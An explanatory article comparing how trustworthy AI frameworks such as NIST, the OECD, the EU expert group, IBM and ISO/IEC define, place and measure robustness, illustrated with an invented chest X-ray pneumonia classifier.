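# Robustness as a pillar of trustworthy AI: how frameworks define it, test it and report it

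## What is a trustworthy AI framework, and what is a pillar?

A trustworthy AI framework is a document that lists the properties an artificial intelligence (AI) system should have to deserve trust, and often explains how to achieve or check them. Each property is a pillar, though frameworks may call it a principle, a characteristic or a requirement. The lists differ in length and wording, but they often include fairness, privacy, transparency and robustness. Robustness is, roughly, an AI system's ability to maintain its performance when conditions change.

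There are many trustworthy AI frameworks. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of 38 countries, keeps an online repository of AI policies from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations. Its entry *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) covers one of the best-known frameworks.

### Trust and trustworthiness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* distinguishes trust, which is an attitude people have, from trustworthiness, which is a property of whatever they trust. The entry deals mainly with trust between people, which is usually seen as reliance plus something extra. One sign of this extra element is that people who trust can be betrayed, whereas someone whose alarm clock fails is at most disappointed. On a strict reading, then, people can rely on an AI system but cannot trust it.

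Writers on AI mostly use a looser sense of trust. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) defines trust as a person's willingness to rely on AI in a situation that involves risk and uncertainty, and trustworthiness as the property that justifies this reliance. The definition leaves out motives and goodwill, which seems right for software.

Even in this looser sense, trust depends on more than the quality of the system. A meta-analysis cited in the same paper found that people's expertise and personality traits predicted how much they trusted AI. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls trust warranted if changing the model's trustworthiness would change the trust. Suppose a supplier quietly made a diagnostic tool worse. If doctors' confidence in it would fall too, their trust was warranted. If their confidence would stay the same because they like the brand, their trust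 was unwarranted, even while the tool was good. Trust that exceeds a system's trustworthiness leads to misuse, and trust that falls short of it leads to disuse. The goal is calibrated trust, a term that *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) takes from the researchers Lee and See, in which users' confidence matches what the system can and cannot do.

An experiment with breast X-rays shows that people can trust a system more than its trustworthiness warrants. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard reporting scale for breast images. Each image came with a suggested grade, which the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when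 the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Ten correct suggestions had apparently been enough to make the radiologists trust the later ones too much.

The researchers made up the suggestions themselves instead of using an AI, so the review *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against applying the percentages directly to practice. An error rate of 12 in 40 is also high for a product on sale. It is hard to say how a lower rate would change the results, since rarer errors would do less damage but might also make readers less alert.

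*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays also followed incorrect AI advice, even after a warning that the system was unreliable. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found both too much trust and too little. Ten studies described over-reliance or related biases. In others, clinicians dismissed alerts, or lost trust after seeing an error even though the system was performing within expected bounds. A framework's pillars are mostly properties of the system, so meeting them makes the system more worthy of trust but does not by itself bring people's trust closer to what the system deserves.

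### Who writes frameworks, and which ones bind

Most trustworthy AI frameworks are not binding. Many companies publish their own, and IBM's *Foundations of trustworthy AI*, which has five pillars, is typical. The usual reference point among government frameworks is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, wrote for voluntary use by organisations of any size and sector. The framework is being revised. In July 2025 the White House instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, so the contents of a government framework can evidently change when a new administration takes office.

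International bodies also write these frameworks. Like a company's web page, the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019, last revised in 2024) is not legally binding, but governments that adhere to it make a political commitment and are expected to do their best to carry it out. Gomstyn, Jonker and McGrath (2024) count 47 adherents in *What is trustworthy AI?*, an IBM explainer.

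Laws can draw on voluntary lists. Gomstyn and her co-writers point to the ethics guidelines that an expert group of the European Commission published in April 2019. The European Union (EU) later cited these non-binding guidelines in the text of its AI Act, which is legally binding. The Act sorts AI systems by risk, and the European Commission lists a "high level of robustness, cybersecurity and accuracy" among the obligations for high-risk systems. These obligations apply from 2 December 2027 for uses in certain sensitive areas, such as employment and border control, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

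The Council of Europe (2026), a human rights organisation separate from the EU, describes its Framework Convention on AI as the first legally binding international treaty meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty had 21 signatories by June 2026, but signatories must still ratify it. The entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database lists only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026, and no date of entry into force for any party.

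Standards organisations, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), write technical documents that fix vocabulary and procedures, and frameworks draw on these documents. For example, NIST takes its definitions of accuracy, reliability and robustness from a joint ISO/IEC specification of 2022. Following a standard is normally voluntary, but a law can give it legal weight. Under EU law, a company that follows a harmonised standard (a European standard cited in the EU's Official Journal) is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement.

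### Why the frameworks are lists

IBM compares checking an AI system to inspecting a house. An inspector checks the wiring, structure and plumbing separately, because a house with sound wiring can still have bad pipes. People also want inspections for different reasons. An insurer needs to set a premium, while a buyer wants to know what they are paying for. A list of pillars lets people find the properties they care about, and lets specialists develop measurements for one property at a time.

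In the framework's chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), NIST argues that a system's trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristics. It considers a system unacceptable if it is very secure but unfair, or accurate but impossible to understand. A single overall score would hide the weakness that a buyer or patient most needs to know about.

NIST acknowledges that addressing the entries on a list one by one will not ensure a trustworthy system, because the entries conflict with each other. For example, when data are sparse, techniques that protect privacy can lower accuracy, which can in turn affect fairness. Accuracy and robustness can also conflict. Analysis can show that such a trade-off exists and how large it is, but which property to favour depends on the values at stake, and NIST leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to human judgement. IBM adds that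 each pillar can be measured in more than one way and that the measures differ in their policy consequences. Two organisations could therefore adopt the same list, test in good faith, and reach opposite conclusions about the same product.

### An example: a classifier that is right 92% of the time

In this invented example, a company sells a classifier, which is a program that sorts inputs into categories. This one sorts chest X-rays by whether they show signs of pneumonia. The company tests it on 1,000 images, and it gets 920 right, or 92%.

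The core of the product is a model, a mathematical function that turns the brightness values of an image into an answer. The system is the model together with everything around it, including the software that fetches and resizes the image, the cut-off above which a score becomes an alert, and the screen where a radiologist sees it. The OECD treats building a model as one phase in the life of an AI system, which runs from planning and design through testing and operation to retirement. The distinction matters because even a good model will give bad answers if the hospital's software crops the edges off every image.

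The company built the model from training data, a collection of X-rays each labelled with the correct answer. A computer repeatedly adjusted the numbers inside the model until its answers largely agreed with the labels. This agreement can come partly from memorising the images, so a score on the training data is weak evidence of how the model will handle new ones. Developers therefore hold some images back as test data and score the model on those. IBM notes that this is the common way to check an AI system under typical operating conditions. But the test images usually come from the same collection as the training images, and so from the same hospitals and scanners, which means the test shows how the model handles new images of a familiar kind.

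Performance is how well a system does its task, by whatever measure suits the task. One such measure is accuracy, which for a classifier is the share of its answers that are correct. The 92% is the product's clean accuracy, meaning its accuracy on ordinary, unaltered test data.

The other 80 answers were either false positives, where the classifier flagged a healthy patient as sick, or false negatives, where it passed a sick patient as healthy. A false negative may send someone home untreated. *Navigating the Spectrum*, a study of AI findings on chest X-rays, gives an example of a false positive in which the software mistakes a harmless shadow for a nodule, and the patient is exposed to radiation from an unnecessary CT scan. In the worst case, a false report of a collapsed lung could lead to a chest tube.

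An accuracy of 92% does not show how many of the 80 errors are missed pneumonias and how many are false alarms. If only 80 of the 1,000 images showed pneumonia, a useless program that always answered "healthy" would also score 92%. Two other measures separate these errors. The false positive rate is the share of healthy cases wrongly flagged as pneumonia, and the false negative rate is the share of pneumonia cases the classifier misses. The always-healthy program would have a false negative rate of 100%. NIST lists both rates as measures to consider. It also says every accuracy figure should come with details of the test method and a realistic test set that represents the conditions of expected use.

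Robustness is relevant to "conditions of expected use" because conditions in a hospital may differ from those in the test. Suppose first that the scanner is ageing and its images have become grainy. Grain is a perturbation, which is a specified change to an input. Other examples are a typing error in a sentence and a rotated photograph. Because the change is specified, a tester can reproduce it by adding a set amount of grain to the same 1,000 images, then count the correct answers again. Without this test, nobody knows whether the new count would be close to 920 or far below it.

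Now suppose the scanner works properly but the hospital is a different one. Its patients are older, its machines come from another manufacturer, and pneumonia is rarer there. The images as a group differ from those the company used, even though nobody has altered any of them. This is distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was built on and the data it receives in use. Altering the old test images can imitate this shift only in part, so the surest check is to collect new ones. Distribution shift can also occur at a hospital that changes nothing, because conditions outside it change. IBM gives the example of a mortgage-approval model when a pandemic arrives.

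Gomstyn and colleagues describe a real example of this pattern, an AI model for detecting sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) that performed well in a training setting but then missed more than two-thirds of cases among hospital patients. They do not explain why. One possible cause is distribution shift, and another is that the early results overstated the model's performance.

Finally, suppose somebody tampers with the image, perhaps to support a false insurance claim. The result may be an adversarial example, an input altered on purpose, often slightly, to make a model err. The tamperer tries small changes to the brightness of many pixels, keeps those that push the model towards the wrong answer, and stops once the answer flips. A radiologist may see no difference between the original and the altered image. Much of the grain in a noisy image lands where it does no harm, because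 it is random, whereas the tamperer picks the change that does the most harm for its size. A classifier can therefore cope with heavy grain and still fail on a much fainter alteration. The company's 1,000 test images contained no tampering, so we can infer almost nothing from the 92% about how many of the 920 correct answers would stay correct if the images were tampered with.

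## Which pillars do the main frameworks name, and where do they put robustness?

Fairness, transparency, privacy and something like robustness each appear in nearly all the main frameworks, but the frameworks differ in where they place robustness. Some make it a pillar of its own, while others pair it with safety or security, or put it under a broader heading such as reliability.

Where a framework puts robustness matters because people who assess a system often divide the work by pillar. A chest X-ray classifier, for example, could fail because of grainy images, images from a different hospital or deliberate tampering. Under some frameworks the same team handles all three problems, while under others security specialists handle tampering and whoever measures performance handles the rest.

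### The lists side by side

The table below compares nine frameworks. IBM, Microsoft, and the consultancies Deloitte and KPMG each published one. The European Commission's expert group published its seven requirements in 2019, and the OECD revised its five principles in 2024. Singapore's government launched AI Verify, a testing framework and software toolkit, in 2022. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 appeared in September 2025 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator.

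| Framework | Pillars | Where robustness stands |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | Explainability, fairness, robustness, transparency, privacy | A pillar of its own |
| AI Verify | Transparency; explainability; repeatability and reproducibility; safety; security; robustness; fairness; data governance; accountability; human agency and oversight; inclusive growth, societal and environmental well-being | A pillar of its own |
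| Deloitte | Transparent and explainable; fair and impartial; robust and reliable; respectful of privacy; safe and secure; responsible; accountable | Shares a pillar with reliability |
| EU expert group | Human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; accountability | Shares a pillar with safety |
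| OECD | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being; rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; accountability | Shares a pillar with security and safety |
| NIST | Validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy; fairness, including the management of harmful bias | Under "valid and reliable" |
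| Microsoft | Fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, accountability | Under "reliability and safety" |
| KPMG | Fairness, transparency, explainability, accountability, data integrity, reliability, security, safety, privacy, sustainability | No pillar of that name; reliability comes closest |
| China's Framework 2.0 | Lists risks instead of pillars: risks inherent in the technology, risks from its use, and knock-on risks | Weak robustness is one of the inherent risks |

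The number of pillars is a poor guide to how much a framework covers. KPMG has ten and the OECD five, partly because KPMG separates transparency and explainability, which the OECD combines. IBM's list of five is narrower in scope because it has no pillar for accountability, human oversight or effects on society. It therefore leaves out most of what depends on the organisation around the system, and a company could score well on all five pillars with a product that benefits nobody.

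China's framework is hard to fit into the table because it is organized around risks. The first version, published in 2024, listed poor robustness as a weakness of large neural networks (models built from many layers of simple connected units), whose performance can fall when their surroundings change or when someone interferes with them. It listed adversarial attack as a separate risk, so tampering with an X-ray could count under either entry.

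### How IBM's four pillars became five

IBM first presented its pillars in August 2018, when its researchers proposed factsheets, documents in which a supplier describes an AI service and the tests it has passed. In an accompanying blog post, reported by VentureBeat, Aleksandra Mojsilovic, then head of AI foundations at IBM Research, named the pillars as fairness, robustness, explainability and lineage. Robustness meant safety from attack and manipulation. Lineage meant a record of how a system was developed, deployed and maintained, so that others could audit it. Mojsilovic argued that strength in one pillar cannot make up for weakness in another, and NIST made a similar argument in 2023.

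The research paper behind the proposal, *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018), instead sorted the elements of trust into basic performance, safety, security and lineage, and split robustness between safety and security. It put robustness to distribution shift, which it called dataset shift, under safety, along with fairness and explainability. It put robustness to adversarial attacks under security, along with the poisoning of training data and the theft of models.

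They grouped distribution shift with fairness because both involve a mismatch between the training data and the data the developers should ideally have used. Ordinary performance figures estimate how often a system errs on data of a known kind. Safety also depends on what the developers don't know, and the biggest unknown in machine learning is the size of this mismatch. Usually the ideal data are those the system will meet in operation, and the mismatch is distribution shift. But the ideal data could also come from a more equitable world than the real one, and then the mismatch is bias.

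For example, the X-ray classifier might read older patients' images less accurately than younger patients'. This would look like unfairness at the original hospital, where it appears as a gap between age groups, and like a lack of robustness at a hospital with more older patients, where overall accuracy falls. Two teams with separate robustness and fairness checklists might both find the problem, or each might leave it to the other.

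Varshney (2021), in *Trustworthy AI*, a set of IBM Research slides, kept distribution shift and fairness together and brought adversarial robustness back into the group. A table in the slides matches qualities of trustworthy people with qualities of trustworthy AI. Accuracy corresponds to competence, while fairness and both kinds of robustness correspond to reliability. The slides use the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge as an example. They illustrate competence with one date, 12 October 2019, when he ran the distance in under two hours, and reliability with a list of 15 races from 2013 onwards, 13 of which he won. The classifier's 92% is evidence of competence in this sense, because it is a good performance on one occasion.

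Meanwhile, IBM's public list was changing. IBM's slides for LF AI Day, an open-source event, still had the four pillars of 2018, with the question "Did anyone tamper with it?" for robustness. In slides from 2019, IBM put its toolkit for attacking and defending models under "Making AI Secure" and factsheets under "Making AI Transparent". The current list drops lineage and adds transparency and privacy. Transparency is partly lineage renamed, since it now includes the factsheets and the question of who trained a system on what data. Privacy is closer to a real addition; in 2018 Arnold and colleagues had treated the theft of sensitive information as one of several security threats.

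Robustness has remained a pillar throughout, but IBM's pages differ on what it covers. IBM's guide to putting AI principles into practice calls the pillar "Adversarial Robustness", which seems to exclude grainy images and use in new hospitals. The IBM page that sets out the five pillars also treats robustness mostly as resistance to attacks, but it mentions "abnormalities in input". IBM's overview of trustworthy AI gives natural and malicious conditions equal weight. A hospital asking whether the X-ray classifier met IBM's robustness pillar would therefore need to specify which page it meant.

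### Robustness joined to safety and security

The EU expert group used "robust" at two levels. It said that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, both technically and socially, because even well-meant systems can do unintentional harm. It then made the technical side the second of its seven requirements, "technical robustness and safety", which has four parts.

- **Resilience to attack and security.** Developers should protect the data, the model and the underlying hardware and software against attackers. They should also consider how people might misuse the system.
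- **Fallback plan and general safety.** The system should have a safe way to continue or stop when something goes wrong. It might switch from a statistical method to fixed rules, or ask a human before going on. The X-ray classifier could decline to judge a very grainy image and pass it to a radiologist.
- **Accuracy.** The system should make correct judgements, and where it cannot avoid occasional errors it should be able to indicate how likely they are.
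- **Reliability and reproducibility.** The system should work properly with a range of inputs and in a range of situations, and it should behave the same way when somebody repeats a test under the same conditions.

Only the first and last parts match what most engineers mean by robustness. A fallback plan, for example, does not help a classifier read a grainy image, but it limits the damage when the classifier fails. It is sensible to ask for one because no system can handle everything.

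Including accuracy under "technical robustness and safety" is more awkward, because a reader who saw only the heading might take an accuracy figure as evidence of robustness. The company that sells the X-ray classifier could correctly report its 92% accuracy there, although the figure comes from unaltered images. The EU's AI Act names accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity separately.

The OECD also combines robustness with security and safety, but leaves accuracy out of the heading. Under its fourth principle, systems should function appropriately in normal use, in foreseeable use or misuse, and in other adverse conditions. The 2024 revision moved two of the principle's 2019 requirements, traceability (records of the data, processes and decisions behind a system) and risk management, to accountability. It added that people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that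 behaves in undesired ways, and that developers should support the integrity of information where technically feasible. The first addition resembles the EU group's fallback plan. The second reflects concern about false content made with AI, and has little to do with robustness as engineers use the word.

These combined pillars encourage teams to look for a wider range of failures. A classifier can fail in the same way whether its images were changed by accident or on purpose, and a team responsible for both is more likely to notice. However, a system that resists intruders very well but handles grainy images poorly could receive the same overall score as one that does the reverse.

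### Robustness under a broader heading

NIST places robustness under "valid and reliable", next to accuracy. Its diagram shows "valid and reliable" as the base for the other characteristics, because NIST considers it a necessary condition of trustworthiness. "Accountable and transparent" is a vertical box beside the others because it relates to all of them. On this arrangement, it makes little sense to ask whether a system is fair or private until it is clear that the system works, including when conditions change.

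NIST puts most attacks under its third characteristic, "secure and resilient", where it lists adversarial examples and data poisoning among the common concerns. For the X-ray classifier, grain and the new hospital would fall under the first characteristic and tampering under the third. Arnold and colleagues made a similar division in 2018, but they put distribution shift under safety. NIST says that resilience relates to robustness and also covers unexpected or adversarial use of a model, and it does not claim a sharp line between the two characteristics.

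The separation has some merit. An attacker, unlike random noise, adapts to defences, so the two problems call for different skills, and many organisations already have a security team. The risk is that the testers never consider attackers, so the base of the diagram looks sound, and that the security team protects the servers without trying to fool the model.

Microsoft does not use the word robustness in any of its six headings, but it covers the idea under "reliability and safety", where it asks that systems respond safely to unanticipated conditions and resist harmful manipulation. Deloitte comes closer to NIST, with "robust and reliable" in one pillar and "safe and secure" in another.

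A recent framework for banks also leaves robustness out of its headings. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026) wrote it to help examiners evaluate how banks use AI, and organised it around "six pillars" and 16 components. None of the components has robustness in its name, though they include operational resilience, cybersecurity, performance monitoring and testing. A bank could plausibly report how well its fraud detector handles unfamiliar transactions in at least three places.

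### NIST's revision of its framework

NIST does not appear to have released its revised version of the *AI Risk Management Framework*. The framework's web page still offers version 1.0, released on 26 January 2023. In July 2024, NIST added a profile, which is a supplement for a particular use or technology, on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). In April 2026, it released a concept note for another profile, on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure.

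The White House's July 2025 instruction to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, among other subjects, applies most directly to the seventh characteristic, "fair, with harmful bias managed". NIST's account of that characteristic discusses equality, equity and discrimination at length. None of the subjects that NIST names from the instruction concerns robustness, so the new version may well leave robustness where it is. But agencies often reorganise documents when they revise them, and NIST has not yet published a draft.

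Its title may change as well. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". Dickey's *AI by any other name?* explains that the order covers websites, reports and policy documents, but that for now the new term refers to the same systems as the old one and agencies need not rewrite existing documents. Version 1.0 can therefore keep its title, but a revised version would presumably have to use the new terms.

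Federal agencies don't yet use the new name consistently. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017) had its new title by the end of September 2026 but still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework". The OCC adopted "Super Intelligence (SI)" in its framework for bank examiners. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that some agencies still write "AI". Readers looking for the new NIST framework may need to search for both terms. The name is also confusing because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system that surpasses the best human minds, while a federal report would now count the X-ray classifier as super intelligence.

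### What surveys of guidelines found

In 2019 Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena published *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines*, which examined how far 84 such documents agree. They found the documents through a systematic web search, labelled the passages that expressed ethical principles, and grouped the labels into 11 principles. No principle appeared in all 84 documents, but five appeared in more than half: transparency in 73, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) in 60, responsibility in 60 and privacy in 47.

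Robustness was not one of the 11. The nearest match was non-maleficence, which included labels such as safety, security, harm and prevention. A guideline could count towards non-maleficence if it asked for tests on noisy data, or if it only asked companies not to build weapons.

*Principled Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2020 by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, examined a smaller, more selective sample of 36 prominent documents. It identified 47 principles and sorted them into eight themes, counting a document towards a theme if it contained at least one of the theme's principles. Fairness and non-discrimination appeared in every document, privacy and accountability in 97% each, transparency and explainability in 94%, and safety and security in 81%. Accuracy was in a separate theme, professional responsibility, which appeared in 78%.

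A larger and more recent survey, *Worldwide AI ethics* (2023) by Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues, reviewed 200 documents and found 17 recurring principles. Transparency again came first, in 82.5% of documents. A combined category of reliability, safety, security and trustworthiness came second, with 78%, just ahead of fairness.

All three surveys therefore found that most guidelines include requirements related to safety, security and reliability. They do not show how many require robustness, because none of them counts it separately. The 81% that Fjeld and colleagues found includes any document with a principle on safety or security, even if it does not mention changed conditions. They also count a document towards a theme if it contains just one of the theme's principles, which makes agreement look broad, since two documents can count towards the same theme without sharing any requirement.

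The documents are also not independent of one another. Jobin and colleagues found that the United States and the United Kingdom together produced about two-fifths of their sample, while Africa and South America were barely represented. Authors also borrow from one another. Arnold and colleagues cite the EU expert group's draft guidelines when they extend trustworthy AI to technical robustness, and an IBM researcher, Francesca Rossi, was a member of that group. NIST adapts its description of an AI system from the OECD's. Borrowing may be how a good idea spreads, but 200 documents that draw on a few earlier ones are weaker evidence of worldwide agreement than 200 written separately.

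### Do shared words mean shared content?

Critics object that the agreement is mostly verbal. Brent Mittelstadt argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) that high-level principles can hide deep political and moral disagreement, because people who want different things can all endorse a word like fairness. Jobin and colleagues similarly found that the documents in their sample differed over what the shared principles meant, why they mattered, whom they applied to and how to put them into practice.

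The objection is clearly right about fairness. Arnold and colleagues point out that fairness has many definitions, some of which provably conflict, so no system can satisfy them all. The problem is milder for robustness. Resisting attacks and tolerating grainy images are different demands, but a developer can pursue both, and few people would call either undesirable. The frameworks differ more in what they include under "robustness" than in what they treat as good. That difference is easier to fix, though it can still mislead a buyer who doesn't know about it.

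A shared vocabulary is still useful when people define its terms differently, because it lets them compare frameworks. NIST publishes crosswalks, which match the items in its framework with those in others, and in 2023 it completed one with Singapore for AI Verify. Crosswalks would be very hard to write if every framework had invented its own terms. Common terms also make gaps visible, so once most lists include robustness, a customer can ask a supplier why its report does not mention it.

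This reply seems sound but incomplete, because comparison needs more than common headings. Mojsilovic likened factsheets to nutrition labels and to Energy Star, the US label for energy-efficient appliances. Those labels work because everyone measures calories and electricity in the same units and by similar procedures. In 2018 Arnold and colleagues knew of no standard way to test sensitivity to distribution shift. They also warned that suppliers who choose their own measures and test conditions may pick ones that make the product look good.

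A hospital comparing two X-ray classifiers, one described under IBM's headings and the other under NIST's, would find robustness as a pillar in the first report and under "valid and reliable" in the second. It would also have to look under "secure and resilient" for the second product's results on tampering, and check whether the first supplier had tested anything besides attacks.

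## What exactly does robustness mean in these frameworks?

Most frameworks define a robust system as one that continues to meet some requirement when conditions change. They differ on which conditions count and on whether the requirement is accuracy, proper functioning in some looser sense, or the safety of the people around the system.

### The definitions side by side

ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), the vocabulary that NIST draws on, defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain its level of performance "under a variety of circumstances". The ISO/IEC 24029 series on assessing the robustness of neural networks uses "under any circumstances" instead, both in its first part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2021), and in the draft of its third, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025).

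Other bodies define robustness without mentioning a level of performance. The OECD's *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)* describes it as the ability to withstand or overcome adverse conditions. The guidelines from PANELFIT, an EU-funded research project, quote the EU expert group's definition, which calls for systems that reliably behave as intended and minimize unintended harm.

| Document | Conditions that count | What the system must do |
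|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC vocabulary, 2022 | "A variety of circumstances" | Maintain its level of performance |
| ISO/IEC 24029 series | "Any circumstances" | Maintain its level of performance |
| NIST | As in the 2022 vocabulary, plus uses nobody anticipated | Maintain its level of performance, and limit harm to people in unexpected settings |
| IBM, article on assessment | Natural conditions and those that attackers create | Remain accurate |
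| IBM, guide to practice | Attacks, to judge by the name "Adversarial Robustness" | Not stated |
| OECD | Adverse conditions, including digital security risks | Withstand or overcome them |
| EU expert group | Changes in the operating environment; people or other systems that may act against it | Behave as intended, minimise unintended harm and prevent unacceptable harm |

A note in the 2022 vocabulary shows that its editors took the entry from another standard and changed "any" to "a variety of". The note gives no reason, but no system could meet the original wording. The X-ray classifier cannot read an entirely black image, or any image during a power cut, yet the 2021 document explicitly allows the circumstances to include hardware failure. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023), an analysis of what machine-learning researchers mean by robustness, also points to the "no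 free lunch" theorems, which imply that every model's performance drops on some data.

The 24029 documents do not apply "any" literally. In the 2021 part, testers begin by asking how robust the system needs to be, a question that a literal reading would already answer. The 2025 draft calls the definition a general goal and breaks it down into narrower properties.

The phrase "a variety of circumstances" has the opposite weakness, because almost anything satisfies it. The company could test its classifier on slightly brighter and darker images, find no change in performance, and truthfully report that performance held up under a variety of circumstances.

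NIST adds to the borrowed definition that a robust system should also limit potential harm to people when it operates in an unexpected setting. A system can meet one of these requirements without meeting the other. For example, a classifier that returns no label for unfamiliar images may do little harm, but it has not maintained its performance.

IBM's article applies a weaker standard in its mortgage example than its definition suggests. The mortgage model counts as robust if it does not "completely fall apart" in a pandemic. A model whose accuracy fell from 92% to 79% would meet that standard, although few people would say it had maintained its level of performance. The OECD's word "overcome" is also lenient, since a system can overcome a problem by failing first and recovering later.

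Many researchers use the word more narrowly. Pichler and Tagliaferri (2026), in *Robust Classification in ML*, describe the common understanding as stability under small, often adversarial, changes to the input. In the logic they propose, a classification is robust at a given input if it also holds for every input close enough to that one. A robust classification can therefore be wrong, as when the X-ray classifier labels a sick patient healthy and does the same for every slight variation of the image.

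The 2025 draft calls this property stability and treats it as only one kind of expected behaviour. Sometimes the output should change with the input, though only within limits. For instance, if an alteration adds a cloudy patch to an image of a healthy lung, a good classifier should assign a higher probability of disease.

### How robustness differs from related properties

A system can be accurate without being robust. Suppose the company adds grain to its 1,000 test images and the classifier now gets 790 right instead of 920. It is accurate on clean images, at 92%, but the drop to 79% suggests that it is not robust to grain. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos too high on every floor and in all weathers is robust but inaccurate.

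In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, reliability means performing as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. A classifier that works for five years at one hospital with a well-kept scanner is reliable, but it isn't robust if its accuracy would collapse at the hospital next door. However, the standards disagree about how the two properties relate. ISO/IEC (2023), the second part of the 24029 series, notes that the quality model in ISO/IEC 25059 treats robustness as one component of reliability. By that model, the five-year classifier would not be fully reliable. Listing the two properties separately seems more useful to a buyer, who may need only one of them.

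Resilience is harder to separate from robustness because the vocabulary's definitions of the two overlap heavily. It defines resilience as a system's capability to maintain its functions and structure in the face of change, and to degrade gracefully when necessary. NIST also describes resilience as the ability to return to normal after an unexpected adverse event, which is easier to distinguish from robustness. Suppose a software update starts cropping the X-rays and the classifier's accuracy collapses. If a monitoring program detects the problem within minutes and restores the old software, the system is resilient but not robust to cropping.

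According to *Safety and Robustness*, an entry in the handbook of the European research network TAILOR, safety protects the environment from the system, and security protects the system from the environment. Robustness differs from both. A classifier on an offline computer that only trusted staff can reach may be very secure, yet grain in an image can still make its answers wrong. A classifier that only sorts old X-rays for a teaching collection is safe even if it is fragile, because its mistakes endanger nobody. A diagnostic classifier that misses one pneumonia in three on every scanner is unsafe, even though it is robust in the sense of steady performance.

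Generalisation is the concept closest to robustness, and NIST puts both under a single heading, "robustness or generalizability". In machine learning, a model usually counts as generalising if it makes few errors on new data of the same kind as its training data. The X-ray classifier does this, but it could still fail at another hospital. Freiesleben and Grote therefore consider generalisation necessary for robustness but not sufficient.

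*Robustness and Generalization* (2010) proves that a learning algorithm generalises if and only if it is "weakly robust", which roughly means that its average error on test samples is close to its average error on training samples. This result is compatible with the claim above because it concerns ordinary new data, with no grain, new hospital or attacker.

### Stable but useless

A program that always answers "healthy" gives the same output when images are grainy, rotated or tampered with. On a test set with 80 pneumonia cases in 1,000, its accuracy stays at 92%, so its performance drop is zero. Its false negative rate also stays constant, at 100%, so someone would have to look at the rate itself, not just the change in it, to see that the program is useless.

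Even this program is not robust on every measure. At a hospital where 300 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, its accuracy would be 70% because the patients are different, even though its answers would stay the same. A definition of robustness therefore needs to specify whether it requires stable output or stable performance.

Hornischer (2026) proves in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* that, under two assumptions, a robust classifier must give every realistic image the same answer, as the constant program does. The first assumption is that a classifier counts as robust only if its answer to every realistic image survives all changes below some fixed size. The second is that any realistic image can be turned into any other by gradual changes, without passing through an unrealistic one. If a classifier called one realistic image healthy and another pneumonia, a chain of realistic images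 would connect the two, with each step smaller than the fixed size. Robustness requires each image in the chain to get the same answer as the one before it, so the classifier would have to call the last image healthy, which contradicts its answer of pneumonia.

The assumption about gradual changes is open to doubt, but Hornischer's main theorem does not use it and relies instead on four general principles about trustworthy behaviour. Any useful classifier has borderline images where a small change flips the answer, so it is unreasonable to demand robustness on every image. The proof still allows a classifier to be robust on nearly all the images that hospitals produce.

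One way to avoid the theorem's conclusion is to let the size of the tolerated change vary from image to image, as Pichler and Tagliaferri's definition does. Hornischer considers this too weak, presumably because the tolerated change could be tiny for the images that matter most. Hornischer finds a probabilistic definition, without a sharp cut-off, more promising.

### A small drop from a low score

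A second classifier gets 60% of the X-rays right on clean images, on grainy images and at every hospital that tries it. The company's product gets 92% right on clean images and 79% on grainy ones. Under the 2025 ISO/IEC draft, a smaller drop in performance means a more robust system, so the second classifier counts as more robust, with a drop of zero against 13 percentage points. Yet the company's product is more accurate on both clean and grainy images. On 1,000 grainy images, it would make 210 mistakes, while the second classifier would make 400.

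The drop still shows how far the 92% figure would mislead a radiologist who relied on it while reading grainy images. But the drop alone is not enough to tell a buyer which product would serve patients better. For that, the buyer needs to know how well each product performs in each condition.

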